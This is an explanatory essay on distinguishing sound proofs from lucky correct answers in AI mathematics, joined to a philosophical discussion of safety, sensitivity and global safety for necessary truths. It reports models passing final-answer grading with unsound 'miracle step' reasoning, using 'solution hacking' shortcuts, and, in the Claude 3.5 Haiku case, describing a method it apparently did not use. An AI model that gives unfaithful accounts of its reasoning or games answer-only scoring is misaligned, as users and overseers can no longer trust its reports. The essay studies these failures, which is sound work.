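# Telling reasoned proofs from lucky correct answers in AI mathematics

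## What is a lucky correct answer in mathematics?

A correct answer in mathematics is lucky when the reasoning offered for it, or the reasoning used to reach it, does not establish that it is true. It may come from a guess, or from a faulty derivation whose errors happen not to change the result. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, regularly produce such answers. Their score is usually based only on the final answer, so a lucky answer gets the same score as a well-reasoned one. The subject matters both to philosophers who study how luck differs from knowledge and to computer scientists who test whether models can reason.

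*Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) prints one model's output in full. The problem asks for all pairs of functions f and g, from the positive integers to the positive integers, that make the two sides of an equation equal for every n. The left side is f^(g(n)+1)(n) + g^(f(n))(n), and the right side is f(n+1) − g(n+1) + 1. The superscripts show how many times a function is applied, so f^2(n) means f(f(n)), not the square of f(n). The reference answer is a single pair, f(n) = n and g(n) = 1.

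The model first tries f(n) = n with g(n) = n. At n = 1 the left side is 2 and the right side is 1, so it discards the pair. It then tries f(n) = n + 1 with g(n) = n, gets 4 = 2 at n = 1, and discards that pair too. Next it proposes a different approach and writes down f(n) = n and g(n) = 1, though nothing in the earlier lines points to this pair. Mang and colleagues call such a jump a "miracle step", one of six kinds of fault in their catalogue. The model substitutes n = 1, gets 2 = 2, and presents the pair as a solution. The final step is meant to show that no other pair works, but it only asserts this.

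The equation has to hold for every n, so one failure at n = 1 is enough to rule a candidate out, and both rejections are valid. The final pair is also correct, but the model tests it only at n = 1, which does not show that it works for other values of n. The missing step is easy to supply, since for any n the left side is n + 1 and the right side is (n + 1) − 1 + 1, which is the same number.

The argument that there is no other solution is much weaker. It starts by assuming that another solution exists, but the model then substitutes g(n) = 1 and f(n) = n back into the equation, so it tests only the pair it already has. The model also misreads f^2(n) as n², which gives n² + 1 = n + 1, and correctly rejects this as an identity for all n. If the equation were right, its failure would refute the model's own answer, but the model uses it as proof that the answer is unique.

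The model skipped the hard part. The problem was a candidate for the 2011 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, and the Olympiad's *Problem Shortlist with Solutions* (2011) contains a full proof. Since g takes only positive values, the equation implies that f(f^(g(n))(n)) is smaller than f(n+1) for every n. If f took its smallest value at some x greater than 1, setting n = x − 1 would produce a still smaller value of f, which is impossible. So f takes its smallest value only at 1. Similar reasoning, carried upward one value at a time, gives f(n) = n for every n. The original equation then reduces to g^n(n) + g(n+1) = 2, and two positive integers that add up to 2 must both be 1, so g(n) = 1 for every n. The model's output contains neither this argument nor a substitute for it.

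### Truth, proof and grading

The model's answer could not have been false, because the pair f(n) = n and g(n) = 1 is the only solution under any circumstances. Philosophers call such a statement a necessary truth, as opposed to a contingent truth, which could have been false, such as the fact that it rained in Amsterdam on a particular day. The textbook chapter *Logic, Math, and Science* gives the usual view that all mathematical truths are necessary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Platonism in the Philosophy of Mathematics* attributes this view to most platonists, who hold that mathematical objects exist independently of human thought, but names the philosopher W. V. Quine as an exception. The usual view makes luck in mathematics hard to define, because people ordinarily call someone lucky to be right when the facts could easily have been different, and on this view mathematical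 facts could not have been different.

A proof is an argument that starts from accepted premises and reaches its conclusion by steps that each follow from earlier ones, with no case left open. Language models often write something that resembles a proof. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a right triangle with shorter sides of 5 cm and 12 cm. If a user asks for the perimeter and tells the model to think step by step, a typical response states that the perimeter is the sum of the sides, uses Pythagoras's theorem to get 25 + 144 = 169 and so a third side of 13 cm, and adds the three lengths to get 30 cm. Researchers call this kind of text a chain of thought. The chain of thought in the triangle problem proves its answer, but the one in the functional-equation problem did not, even though it also had numbered steps and a confident ending.

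Standard tests do not distinguish lucky correct answers from reasoned ones. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) observe in *Right Answer, Wrong Method* that scientific benchmarks typically score a model on final answers. A program compares the model's final answer with a reference answer and gives credit if the two match, so the functional-equation output would earn full marks. Mang and colleagues call a solution that is marked correct despite unsound reasoning a false positive.

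Having a computer check the argument itself is one way to avoid relying on appearances. Lean is a programming language and proof assistant that checks every step of a proof. *Introduction to Lean*, a university lecture, explains that Lean relies on a small core program, the kernel, for this checking, so bugs in the much larger system around the kernel do not let a bad proof through.

### Four questions about one solution

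When someone asks whether a model "got it right", they may be asking any of four things:

- Is the answer true?
- Is the written argument valid, in the sense that its steps establish the answer?
- Did that argument produce the answer, or did the answer come from somewhere else?
- What may a reader conclude, given what that reader is able to check?

In the functional equation example, the model's answer is correct but its argument is invalid. The output does not show whether the written steps produced the pair f(n) = n and g(n) = 1. The Olympiad's rules kept the shortlist confidential only until the 2012 contest, so the model's training text could have included the problem and its answer. The model could also have guessed, since these are about the simplest functions there are.

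In another of Mang and colleagues' examples, an invalid argument does seem to have produced the correct answer. A process moves a point in three stages: reflect it in the x-axis, shift it up by 2, then reflect it in the y-axis. After six runs of the process the point is at (−7, −1), and the problem asks where it started. The model worked backwards but counted each stage as a whole run, so it stopped after undoing six stages, or two runs, and reported (−7, −1). This is correct because two runs return any point to its earlier position, so after four runs the point was back where it started. Its solution doesn't include this fact. As far as anyone can tell from the text, the model reached its answer by following the incorrect steps it wrote down.

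A model can also give a valid derivation that isn't how it got its answer. Barez and colleagues report a finding by Lindsey and colleagues, who traced the internal computations that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model made by Anthropic, uses to add 36 and 59. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method children learn at school, adding digit by digit and carrying the one. That is a valid way to derive 95, but it left out that the answer came partly from something like a lookup table, with an entry for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. Researchers call written reasoning faithful when it reflects what actually led to the answer. Barez and colleagues point out that a faithful account can still be unsound, because the model's actual reasoning may be wrong. An unfaithful account also doesn't mean that the answer was lucky. The lookup method may be dependable for sums of this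 size, and the carrying method proves the answer whether or not the model used it.

A recent discovery illustrates the separate question of what a reader may conclude. The Jacobian conjecture was a famous claim in algebra. Roughly, it held that if a polynomial map can be undone near every point, then a single polynomial map undoes it everywhere. On 20 July 2026 Levent Alpöge announced an explicit map in three dimensions, found with the help of the AI system Claude Fable, for which the claim fails. The mathematician Terence Tao went through the example in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog *What's new*. A brief calculation shows that the map's Jacobian determinant, which determines whether a map can be undone locally, equals −2 everywhere. The points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all map to (−1/4, 0, 0), so no single map can undo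 it everywhere.

A reader who does these sums knows that the conjecture is false in three dimensions, without needing to know how Fable arrived at the formula. Tao writes that the construction, presented in this bare form, looks like "a massive miracle". Mang and colleagues use a similar phrase for a fault, but here the reader has everything needed to check the construction. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) also verified the map in Isabelle, another proof assistant, in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*.

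A reader of the functional-equation output can confirm with one line of algebra that the pair is a solution. The output gives no reason to believe that it is the only solution, although another reader who has the Olympiad's shortlist can be sure that it is.

### Luck in finding and luck in being right

A philosophical distinction between two kinds of luck fits these cases. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck* credits it to Mylan Engel Jr., who in 1992 separated being lucky to have one's evidence (evidential luck) from being lucky that one's belief is true (veritic luck). Engel argues that only veritic luck is incompatible with knowledge. Suppose a bank robber's mask slips and the teller sees that the robber is the bank's president. The teller was lucky to get that glimpse, but knows who the robber is. This is evidential luck. An example of veritic luck is a card player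 who likes jacks and for that reason believes, correctly, that the top card of a shuffled 32-card deck is the jack of hearts. The player had no evidence about the card and only a one-in-32 chance of being right.

Hamid Vahid disputes that evidential luck is always harmless. He holds that a person also lacks knowledge if they could easily have lacked their justification. This rule would implausibly imply that a teller who recognizes a robber when his mask slips does not know who the robber is, because the teller could easily have been looking down at the cash drawer.

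Luck in discovery is harmless in mathematics. A mathematician may find a proof through a chance remark or a botched calculation, and if the proof holds, its origin does not count against it. The same goes for a model that produces the right formula on its thousandth attempt. Luck is harmful when an answer is right but has no proof or other adequate support. The functional-equation output contains some of each kind. Guessing the pair would have been harmless if the model had then checked it for every n. Guessing that there are no other pairs is harmful because the model used the guess in place of an argument.

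Solution hacking is related to luck but distinct from it. Ren and colleagues use the term for shortcuts that replace the derivation a problem calls for with guessing, recall, partial search or pattern-spotting. They judge a technique by the role it plays. Testing candidate roots of an equation is legitimate if it is an accepted method for the problem and the candidates cover every possibility. Recalling an answer and checking it against a single condition, without ruling out other candidates, is a hack.

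An example from Ren and colleagues shows that an answer found by a shortcut is not always lucky. The problem gives a 32-digit number and asks for the six consecutive primes whose product it is. The model took the sixth root, about 200,162, tested nearby odd numbers for primality, and multiplied runs of six primes until one matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a hack because it bypasses the number theory that the problem was supposed to test. The solution is weak evidence of skill in number theory, but it does prove the answer, because the six primes multiply to the given number and a whole number has only one factorisation into primes.

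### Why the difference matters

Final-answer scores overstate how well models reason. Across the models that Ren and colleagues tested, 8.2% to 44.1% of the answers credited as correct were hacks. These figures include conclusive searches, like the one for the six primes, that did not depend on luck. They also miss some hacks, because the automatic judge caught only about 61% of those that human experts had identified. Mang and colleagues gave a small model, whose training rewarded only final answers, up to 1,024 attempts at each problem from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination. It reached the right answer at least once on about 58% of the problems, but did so with reasoning that a second model judged sound on only 26.7%.

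An unsound method may also fail on the next problem. Suppose the question about the moving point had specified four runs of the process instead of six, with the point still ending at (−7, −1). The correct starting point would still be (−7, −1), but the model would have answered (−7, 3) by undoing one stage per run. Its full marks on the six-run version would not have predicted this error.

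## Why do safety and sensitivity pass a lucky guess at a necessary truth?

Philosophers have two well-known tests for veritic luck, the kind that keeps a true belief from being knowledge. A belief is sensitive if the person would not have held it by the same method had it been false. It is safe if the person could not easily have held it by the same method and been wrong. Both tests give sensible results for beliefs about the time or the weather, but anyone who believes a mathematical truth passes both, even someone who guessed.

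### Possible worlds and counterfactuals

Both tests concern what would have happened in other circumstances, which philosophers usually describe in terms of possible worlds. A possible world is a complete way that things could have been, and the actual world is one of them. A necessary truth holds in every possible world, while a contingent truth holds in the actual world but not in all the others. A counterfactual, written A □→ B, is a statement of the form "if A were true, B would be true". On the standard account, which Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed, it is true when B holds in the closest worlds where A holds, meaning those most similar to the actual world. For example, "If I had dropped the glass, it would have broken" is true if the glass breaks in worlds that differ from ours in little besides the drop, even if it survives in a remote world where the floor is made of foam.

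How similar two possible worlds are depends on what people are talking about. Roland and Cogburn, in *Anti-Luck Epistemologies and Necessary Truths*, use the example of Julius Caesar commanding an army in Iraq. It is true that he would have used nuclear weapons if the conversation is about his ruthlessness, and true that his troops would have built huge walls around the cities if it is about his campaigns in Gaul. This vagueness causes trouble for many uses of safety and sensitivity, but in mathematics the result is the same however one measures similarity.

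### The two conditions

Robert Nozick introduced sensitivity in his book *Philosophical Explanations* (1981). In an abridged version of the argument, *Knowledge and Scepticism* (1988), he begins with two requirements for knowledge: a statement p is true, and a person S believes it. He then adds that if p were not true, S would not believe it. With ¬ for "not" and B(p) for "S believes p", the condition is:

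¬p □→ ¬B(p)

To apply the sensitivity condition, one considers the closest worlds in which p is false and checks whether S, using the same method, still believes p there. *Towards an Account of Epistemic Luck for Necessary Truths* (Collin, 2018) explains why the method must stay the same with Nozick's example of a grandmother who sees that her visiting grandson is well. Had he been ill, her family would have told her he was well to spare her feelings, and she would have believed them. She still knows that he is well, because she can see him, so what she would have believed on her family's word doesn't count against her knowledge.

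Ernest Sosa proposed a version of safety in 1999. It says that if S were to believe p, p would be true:

B(p) □→ p

On Lewis's account of counterfactuals, the safety condition would be too easy to satisfy. Every true belief would be safe, because the closest world to the actual world is the actual world itself. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* explains that Sosa, like Nozick, therefore reads such counterfactuals more strictly, requiring p to be true in all the close worlds where S believes it by the same method.

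Two other philosophers gave safety somewhat different forms. Timothy Williamson's version, from 2000, is that someone who knows something could not easily have been wrong in a similar case. Šuster (2017), in *Lucky Math*, quotes Duncan Pritchard's 2005 version, which Pritchard stated only for contingent statements. It requires that in most nearby worlds where S forms a belief about p in the same way, S believes p only when p is true. Pritchard later made this stricter for the very closest worlds, where he allows no false beliefs at all. The simple form of safety that these versions share is:

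In every (or nearly every) close world, if S believes p by the same method, then p is true.

A belief can be safe or sensitive without being both. In Alvin Goldman's example, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses, a woman called Mary correctly believes her temperature is 38°C because an unreliable thermometer happens to show it. In the closest world where her temperature is different, her son distracts her and she forms no belief about it, so her actual belief is sensitive. In another close world she reads the thermometer and believes something false, so her belief is not safe. The belief that one is not a brain in a vat, being fed false experiences by a machine, is safe if no world where one is such a brain is close. But it isn't sensitive, because a brain in a vat would hold it too.

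### The stopped clock

Both conditions work well on a case that goes back to Bertrand Russell. In Roland and Cogburn's version, Sam looks up at Big Ben at three o'clock and comes to believe that it is three. He has a good reason for his belief, but it is true only by luck, because the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier.

To test for sensitivity, suppose it had been 2:55 instead of three o'clock when Sam looked. The clock would still have shown three, and Sam would still have believed it, so his belief is not sensitive. It isn't safe either, because he could easily have passed five minutes earlier and believed falsely that it was three. A working clock would have shown 2:55 at 2:55, and Sam would have believed that instead, so his belief would have passed both tests.

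In every world compared, Sam must form his belief the same way, by looking at Big Ben and trusting it. Roland and Cogburn call this requirement the Constancy Principle. Varying the time while keeping the method fixed shows that the stopped clock's display doesn't depend on the time. A mathematical fact can't be varied in this way because it is the same in every world.

### Why a necessary truth always passes

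Suppose that p is a necessary truth and that S believes it by some method M. Sensitivity follows in three steps:

1. Since p is true in every possible world, there is no world in which p is false.
2. Sensitivity fails only if S believes p by method M in the closest worlds where p is false.
3. There are no such worlds, so sensitivity cannot fail.

Logicians say that a condition like this holds vacuously, just as "every phone in this room is switched off" is true of a room without phones. Lewis's account counts a counterfactual as true when its "if" part is impossible. Many people find the results odd. Roland and Cogburn give the example that if Thomas Hobbes had squared the circle, his *Leviathan* would be more important than Kant's *Critique of Pure Reason*. The standard account makes this true simply because nobody could square the circle.

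The argument for safety is different, because it doesn't involve an impossible supposition:

1. Since p is true in every possible world, it is true in every world of any group one cares to pick.
2. The close worlds in which S believes p by method M are one such group.
3. So p is true in all of them, and the belief is safe.

This group of worlds includes at least the actual world, so the condition holds trivially rather than vacuously. There are beliefs to check, but none of them could turn out false. Roland and Cogburn think philosophers overlooked this because they concentrated on counterfactuals whose "if" part is impossible and neglected those whose "then" part could not be false. Sosa had criticised sensitivity because it is hard to make sense of supposing a necessary truth to be false. His own condition avoids that supposition, but every belief in a necessary truth still satisfies it.

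Neither argument uses any information about M, so M could be a careful proof, a coin toss or a dream. *Groundwork for an Explanationist Account of Epistemic Coincidence* (Faraci 2019) discusses a 1986 passage in which Lewis made a similar point. Lewis observed that someone who believes a necessary truth cannot be wrong, "no matter how it came to be believed". He concluded that it makes little sense to demand an infallible method in such matters, because the demand is too easy to meet.

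Faraci compares two people who believe that 89 is prime. Leo believes it because 89 appears on a list headed "Some Prime Numbers" in a textbook that has been accurate in the past. The heading is a mistake. The list contains Fibonacci numbers, a sequence in which each number is the sum of the two before it, and 89 happens to be both a Fibonacci number and a prime. Lisa believes it because she has checked the possible factors of 89 and found only 1 and 89. Both beliefs are sensitive and safe, so the two conditions fail to distinguish Leo, who is right by coincidence, from Lisa, who is not.

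### Two broken calculators

Roland and Cogburn give a mathematical version of the stopped clock. A neighbour's experiments with plasma have damaged Sam's calculator, so that it now identifies every number as prime. Sam doesn't know this. He picks 131,071 at random, uses the calculator to check whether it is prime, and believes the result. The number is in fact prime.

The calculator is stuck on "prime", just as the clock was stuck on one time, so it would have given the same answer for 131,072, which is even. Sam's belief is sensitive if he would not have believed 131,071 to be prime had it not been. There are no possible worlds in which 131,071 is not prime, so on the standard account this conditional is trivially true, as is the alternative that he would still have believed it. His belief is also safe, because 131,071 is prime in every close world where he believes that it is. Both results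 would be the same if the calculator worked.

One could object that Sam isn't justified in believing this without a proof, so the problem is poor justification and not luck. Roland and Cogburn acknowledge that their example depends on rejecting this view. But people do accept results from calculators they have no reason to distrust, and few would say that all these people are unjustified.

Pritchard's example, which Šuster quotes, involves a calculator with a different fault, which is that it generates answers at random. Mathema uses it to find the product of 12 and 13, and it happens to show 156. He believes that 12 × 13 = 156, which is true.

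Mathema's calculator could easily have misled him about the question he asked. Suppose it picks a whole number from 1 to 1,000, each equally likely. Then in 999 out of 1,000 similar situations he would have come to believe something false, such as that 12 × 13 = 704. Those situations don't count against the safety of his belief that 12 × 13 = 156, because he doesn't hold that belief in them. He holds it only in the one remaining situation, where it is true.

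### Adjusting the threshold or the method

Some versions of safety require only that a belief be true in nearly all of the close worlds where the person holds it. Roland and Cogburn consider this change because it deals with a problem in Lewis's account, which makes every true belief safe. The changed version correctly counts Sam's belief at Big Ben as unsafe, because he could have passed the stopped clock at many different times, and in most of those cases his belief would have been false.

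The change doesn't solve the problem with the calculators. A statement that is true in all the close worlds is also true in nearly all of them, so any belief that met the stricter threshold also meets the looser one. Tightening the threshold doesn't help either. Pritchard's later version sets one standard for the very closest worlds and another for those slightly further away, but a mathematical truth holds in all of them.

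A more precise description of the method makes no difference either. Blome-Tillmann points out in *Sensitivity Actually* that there are no worlds in which the belief is false, so for sensitivity it cannot matter which method the person uses in them. Similar reasoning applies to safety. One could describe Sam's method as "using a calculator", "using this calculator" or "using a calculator that calls every number prime". Each description picks out a different group of worlds, but 131,071 is prime in all of them. Choosing the right description of a method, known as the generality problem, is usually hard for theories of this kind, but here every choice gives the same answer.

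### Nozick's exemption

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nozick admitted that sensitivity cannot be a condition for knowing necessary truths and limited it to contingent ones. This restriction is consistent and avoids the absurd conclusion that Sam's belief about 131,071 counts as knowledge merely because it is sensitive. But sensitivity then does not apply to mathematics or logic, so a condition that also covered those subjects would be preferable, other things being equal.

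Collin thinks that any such restriction gives up too much. A theory of luck should explain what lucky true beliefs have in common, and a lucky belief about arithmetic seems lucky in much the same way as a lucky belief about the time. For safety, leaving out necessary truths isn't even enough. Collin imagines a man who takes a hallucinogen and comes to believe that objects contract when they move, which is true according to relativity. A world without this effect would need different laws of nature, so no such world is close, and the man's belief is safe. A safety theorist who exempts necessary truths would therefore have to exempt the laws of nature as well.

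Blome-Tillmann shows that the exemption also causes problems for everyday beliefs. Because of a technical fault, a broadcaster shows last year's Wimbledon final instead of this year's. Hannah sees Roger Federer win and believes that he has won this year's final, which he has also just done. Sensitivity explains why she doesn't know this, since she would still have believed that he won if he had lost.

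Now suppose that Hannah, who doesn't know whether 4657 is prime, infers from what she saw that "Federer just won the men's final or 4657 is a prime number". Since 4657 is prime, the whole sentence is necessarily true, so her belief in it is automatically sensitive. She is lucky for the same reason as before, but sensitivity can no longer explain why. Exempting the sentence from the sensitivity condition would avoid the wrong verdict but would still not explain why she doesn't know it.

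Nozick's theory also has an adherence condition, which requires that S would believe p if p were true. Blome-Tillmann says that Nozick added it because he knew that beliefs in necessary truths are always sensitive. Nozick's chapter also gives a non-mathematical reason. Operators stimulate the brain of a man floating in a tank and make him believe that he is in a tank. He wouldn't believe this if he were not in one, so the belief is sensitive. But it fails adherence, because the operators could have given him any belief, and in close worlds where he is in the tank, he doesn't believe that he is.

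Adherence can exclude some lucky beliefs about mathematics. Mathema fails it because in most close worlds his calculator would have shown a different number, and he would not have believed that the product was 156. Sam passes because his calculator would have shown that 131,071 was prime every time he asked. Adherence therefore excludes a guess that could easily have come out differently, but not a bad rule that gives the same answer every time.

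### A language model's answer

The same reasoning applies to language models, whether or not they have beliefs, because "the model answers p" can replace "S believes p".

A model correctly gave f(n) = n and g(n) = 1 as the only solution to a functional equation, but without a valid argument that there are no others. Testing for sensitivity would require a world in which the equation had different solutions, and there isn't one. Testing for safety would mean looking at similar runs in which the model gives the same answer. The answer is correct in all of them, including those where the model guessed. A model that had written out the full Olympiad proof would get the same result on both tests.

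The tests can still detect a lucky guess about a contingent fact. Suppose someone asks a model with no access to weather data whether it is raining in Amsterdam. It says yes, and it is raining. It would have said yes on a dry day too, so its answer is neither sensitive nor safe. The tests miss lucky guesses in mathematics because of the subject matter, and they would miss a human's lucky guesses there too.

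In mathematics, the two tests also give the same result as checking whether the answer is true. A true statement always passes, and a model that asserts a false one fails both tests because the statement is false in every world, including the actual one. The tests therefore add nothing for someone who has already compared the model's answer with a reliable reference answer, and anyone without one would first have to find out whether the answer is true. In either case, the tests don't show whether the written argument is valid or whether it produced the answer.

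Even a very low success rate would not change this. Suppose a model tried a contest problem 1,024 times and got the right number once. That answer would still be safe, because the 1,023 failed attempts gave different answers.

A model that guesses correctly could easily have reached a false answer instead. Mark Sainsbury, whom Šuster quotes, says a guess is lucky because the way the person reached the belief might easily have led to a false one. Sam could have gone wrong with other numbers that his calculator would also have called prime, and Mathema if his calculator had shown a different product. Simple safety excludes these errors because they concern different statements, and proposals such as global safety try to include them.

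## Can the two conditions be repaired for mathematics?

The usual way to repair safety for mathematics is global safety, which also counts other beliefs the person could easily have formed by the same method. Mathema, with his random calculator, then fails because he could easily have believed that 12 × 13 was some other number. This deals with most guesses, but it leaves open which other beliefs count, and critics have described lucky beliefs that seem to pass whichever ones are counted. Some of these critics want a requirement about explanation instead. Others keep the two conditions but apply them to worlds in which mathematics is different.

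### Counting other beliefs

Hirvelä's *Global Safety* (2019) gives a reason for the change that doesn't depend on mathematics. Suppose a football team wins 2–0 but would have won by more in most nearby worlds. The exact score could easily have been different, but the fans were not lucky, because they would have got a result at least as good anyway. Whether something is lucky therefore depends partly on what would have happened instead. For a belief, that includes the other beliefs the person might have formed.

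The change to global safety is also needed for some contingent truths. In a case Hirvelä takes from John Greco, a colour-blind man correctly believes that a frog is green, in an area where every frog was bound to be green. His belief is safe, although he can't tell green from red. Global safety also counts the false belief he could easily have formed by looking at something red.

Global safety has three main versions. Pritchard's keeps the basis of the belief fixed, such as the calculator's display, and lets its content vary:

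In most nearby worlds, and in all the very closest ones, where S forms a belief on the same basis, that belief is true.

Williamson's version lets both vary a little:

In every close world where S believes a statement close to p, on a basis close to the actual one, that statement is true.

Clarke-Doane and Baras (2019), in *Modal Security*, illustrate this with a restaurant customer who calculates tips using rules that are generally unreliable but give the right answer, $2.00, for 20% of $9.98. The rules would give that answer every time, so the customer's belief is unsafe only because the same rules give wrong answers for similar sums.

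Hirvelä's own version is:

S's answer is true in most nearby worlds where S answers the same question by the same virtuous method, and in all the very closest of those worlds.

A virtuous method uses a person's stable disposition to get things right in some field, in suitable conditions. Hirvelä adds the restriction to one question because people can know one thing even when they could easily be wrong about another. For example, Sofia looks at a bowl in which the apples are real and all the other fruits are convincing plastic copies. She could easily have been wrong about what is in the bowl, but she still knows that the bowl is on the table.

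An auditor checking a student's or a model's answers would need different evidence for each version. For Pritchard's, the auditor would identify the method and look at all the results it could easily have produced. For Williamson's, the auditor would look at neighbouring problems, and for Hirvelä's, at further attempts at the same problem. A model that finds the right number only once in 1,024 attempts fails all three versions if its attempts count as uses of one method.

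### A rule that works four times in 360

A student simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the 6 in each number and gets 1/4, which is correct. The same rule turns 16/65 into 1/5, which is wrong because 1/5 equals 13/65.

To see how often the rule works, write the fraction as (10a + b)/(10b + c), where the digits a, b and c run from 1 to 9 and b is the digit to cancel. There are 360 such fractions smaller than 1. If a is less than b, the fraction is always smaller than 1, which gives 36 × 9 = 324 cases. If a equals b, it is smaller than 1 only when c is greater than b, which gives another 36. Cancelling b leaves a/c, and this is correct when

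(10a + b)/(10b + c) = a/c, or equivalently c(9a + b) = 10ab.

For 16/64, both sides of the second equation are 60. For 16/65, the left side is 75 and the right side is still 60. Only four of the 360 fractions satisfy the equation: 16/64 = 1/4, 19/95 = 1/5, 26/65 = 2/5 and 49/98 = 4/8.

The student's belief that 16/64 = 1/4 is safe and sensitive, like any belief in a necessary truth. It also meets Nozick's adherence condition, because the student would cancel the 6s every time. On Pritchard's version of safety, the belief is unsafe if the student could easily have been given a different fraction to simplify, since the rule gives a false result for 356 of the 360 fractions. On Williamson's version, it is unsafe if neighbouring fractions count as close, since 16/64 is the only fraction from 16/61 to 16/69 for which the rule works.

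Hirvelä's version gives the same result for a different reason. Cancelling the digits in 16/64 gives 1/4 every time, so the student is in no danger of getting that question wrong. His belief fails only because cancelling digits is not a virtuous method, since it does badly on other fractions.

Sam's calculator, which identifies every number as prime, is a harder case for Hirvelä, who treats relying on a calculator as a virtuous method even when that calculator is faulty. If Sam's question is whether 131,071 is prime, he will get the true answer every time, and his belief passes. It fails only if his question was wider, such as whether a number he picks at random is prime. Hirvelä's rough guidelines for identifying the question, based on the person's practical interests and the context, don't clearly settle Sam's case.

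### The generality problem

The verdicts on the student assume that his method was to cancel the shared digit. Other descriptions fit what he did with 16/64 equally well:

| Description of the method | Fractions it covers | Correct results |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel the shared digit | 360 | 4 (1.1%) |
| Cancel a shared 6 or 9 | 120 | 4 (3.3%) |
| Cancel a shared 6 | 48 | 2 (4.2%) |
| Cancel in 16/64, 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98 | 4 | 4 (100%) |

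Under the last description, the student can't go wrong, so his belief is globally safe. This is the generality problem, which simple safety avoids in mathematics but global safety does not.

The last description is wrong if the student would also cancel in 16/65, because his rule then covers more than the four fractions. But this test doesn't help distinguish a student who cancels only in those four, out of habit, from one who cancels only after checking that c(9a + b) = 10ab. Their records would be the same, although only the second student has a reason to think the result is right.

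Hirvelä finds the same difficulty in Pritchard's version. Tom takes his temperature with a thermometer picked at random from a box, and it happens to be the only one that works. If his basis is "this working thermometer", his belief is safe, although he could easily have picked another and been wrong. If the basis were very broad, such as "using one's eyes" or "doing arithmetic", almost no belief would be safe, because almost everyone could easily have made some mistake that way.

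Closeness between statements is no easier to define. Suppose a statement is close to p if it is true in some world near one where p is true. Hirvelä points out that no mathematical falsehood would then be close to a mathematical truth, because mathematical falsehoods aren't true in any possible world. Williamson's version would therefore leave out the errors it is meant to include.

Williamson doesn't claim that one can always judge whether two bases are close before judging whether the person knows. Hirvelä objects that the condition explains less if the judgment about knowledge comes first. Clarke-Doane and Baras concede that they have no helpful account of "similar enough", but reply that almost any serious theory of knowledge faces a version of the generality problem. That is a fair answer to a rival theorist, but it doesn't help an auditor, who must choose a family of problems before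 interpreting a success rate.

### Luck that never runs out

Even if we settled how to describe the method, that would not exclude a lucky method that always gives true answers. Roland and Cogburn imagine that Sam's calculator is broken but a benevolent demon, unknown to Sam, makes it display only correct answers. If the demon is part of the method, Sam could not easily reach a false belief about any sum. So his belief is globally safe, but Roland and Cogburn don't think he has knowledge.

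A safety theorist can reply that the demon isn't part of Sam's method, and that without it the calculator would often have misled him. Roland and Cogburn answer that safety theorists usually define methods by what produces the belief, whether or not the person is aware of it. Safety theorists would need a rule that excludes the demon but includes the circuits of a working calculator, which Sam knows just as little about.

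Another possible reply is that Sam does have knowledge. Faraci describes a similar case, in which Eula's computer generates random numbers but delivers only primes in every possible world. Clarke-Doane and Baras answer that a generator isn't really random if it has to deliver primes, and that a really random one could easily have delivered something else. Bogardus and Perrin (2020) report this answer in *Knowledge is Believing Something Because It's True* and agree with it, although they reject Clarke-Doane and Baras's wider view. By the same reasoning, a calculator with an unfailing demon is an odd but dependable instrument. This is easier to accept if the demon is always there than if it was there by chance.

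Carter explains in *A Problem for Pritchard's Anti-Luck Virtue Epistemology* that Pritchard gave up analysing knowledge by safety alone and added an ability condition, which requires that knowledge arise from the person's cognitive ability. In Pritchard's example, Temp forms beliefs about a room's temperature by reading a broken thermometer that gives random readings. A hidden helper adjusts the temperature to match each reading, so Temp's beliefs are always true. Pritchard says that Temp lacks knowledge because the facts change to fit his beliefs, when his beliefs should fit the facts.

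Roland and Cogburn accept this diagnosis of Temp but deny that it carries over to Sam. Nobody can change a mathematical fact to match a display, so the demon has to change the display to match the fact. Sam's belief therefore fits the facts in the right direction. Like the owner of a working calculator, he trusts a display he has no reason to doubt. If ability explains the owner's success, it is hard to see why it doesn't explain Sam's. In *Pritchard's Epistemology and Necessary Truths*, Roland and Cogburn (2024) extend the argument to Pritchard's completed theory and find that his later move from luck to risk doesn't help either. They end with what they call a radical suggestion, that the fault in such cases may lie in the person's failure to form a proper belief, with luck playing no special part.

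A list can play the same role as the demon. Melchior (2020), in *Sensitivity, safety, and impossible worlds*, imagines René, who in 1950 belongs to a cult devoted to Pierre de Fermat. The cult has a document that lists, without proofs, the theorems Fermat proved and his last theorem, which nobody had yet proved. René believes everything on the list, and all of it is necessarily true, so he could not easily have got a false belief from it. People do gain knowledge from textbooks that omit the proofs, but in those cases somebody has proved the theorem, whereas nobody had proved Fermat's last theorem by 1950.

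In *Knowledge, Modal Robustness, and Mathematical Platonism*, Gaultier (2025) supposes that God assigns each human being one belief without considering whether it is true, and makes forming it essential to that person's existence. Michael Caine gets a false belief. Jane Austen suddenly becomes convinced, in 1810, of Fermat's last theorem, which she has never heard of. There is no possible world in which she forms a different belief in this way, so her belief is both safe and sensitive. Gaultier concludes that the two conditions do not exclude luck, even together.

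Gaultier admits that no ordinary belief is plausibly essential to anyone, but he needs only a conceivable case. A safety theorist could answer by counting other people's beliefs too, since God's method gave Caine a false one. None of the three versions does this, because they all concern what S might have believed. The change would raise the question of which other people count.

Safety theorists can also retreat to the claim that safety is necessary but not sufficient for knowledge, which cases of safe ignorance don't refute. Both Hirvelä and Collin find this retreat unsatisfying, because a safety condition was meant to explain what makes a true belief lucky.

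### Zhao's dilemma

Defenders of global safety can often escape a counterexample by redescribing the method or the question. Suppose Mia asks a customer in a sports bar how a football match ended, and he correctly says that it was a tie. He could easily have given her a wrong score, since fans there are often mistaken about scores but reliable about results. Yet Mia seems to know that it was a tie. The defender can say that the exact score answers a different question, so the possible error doesn't count.

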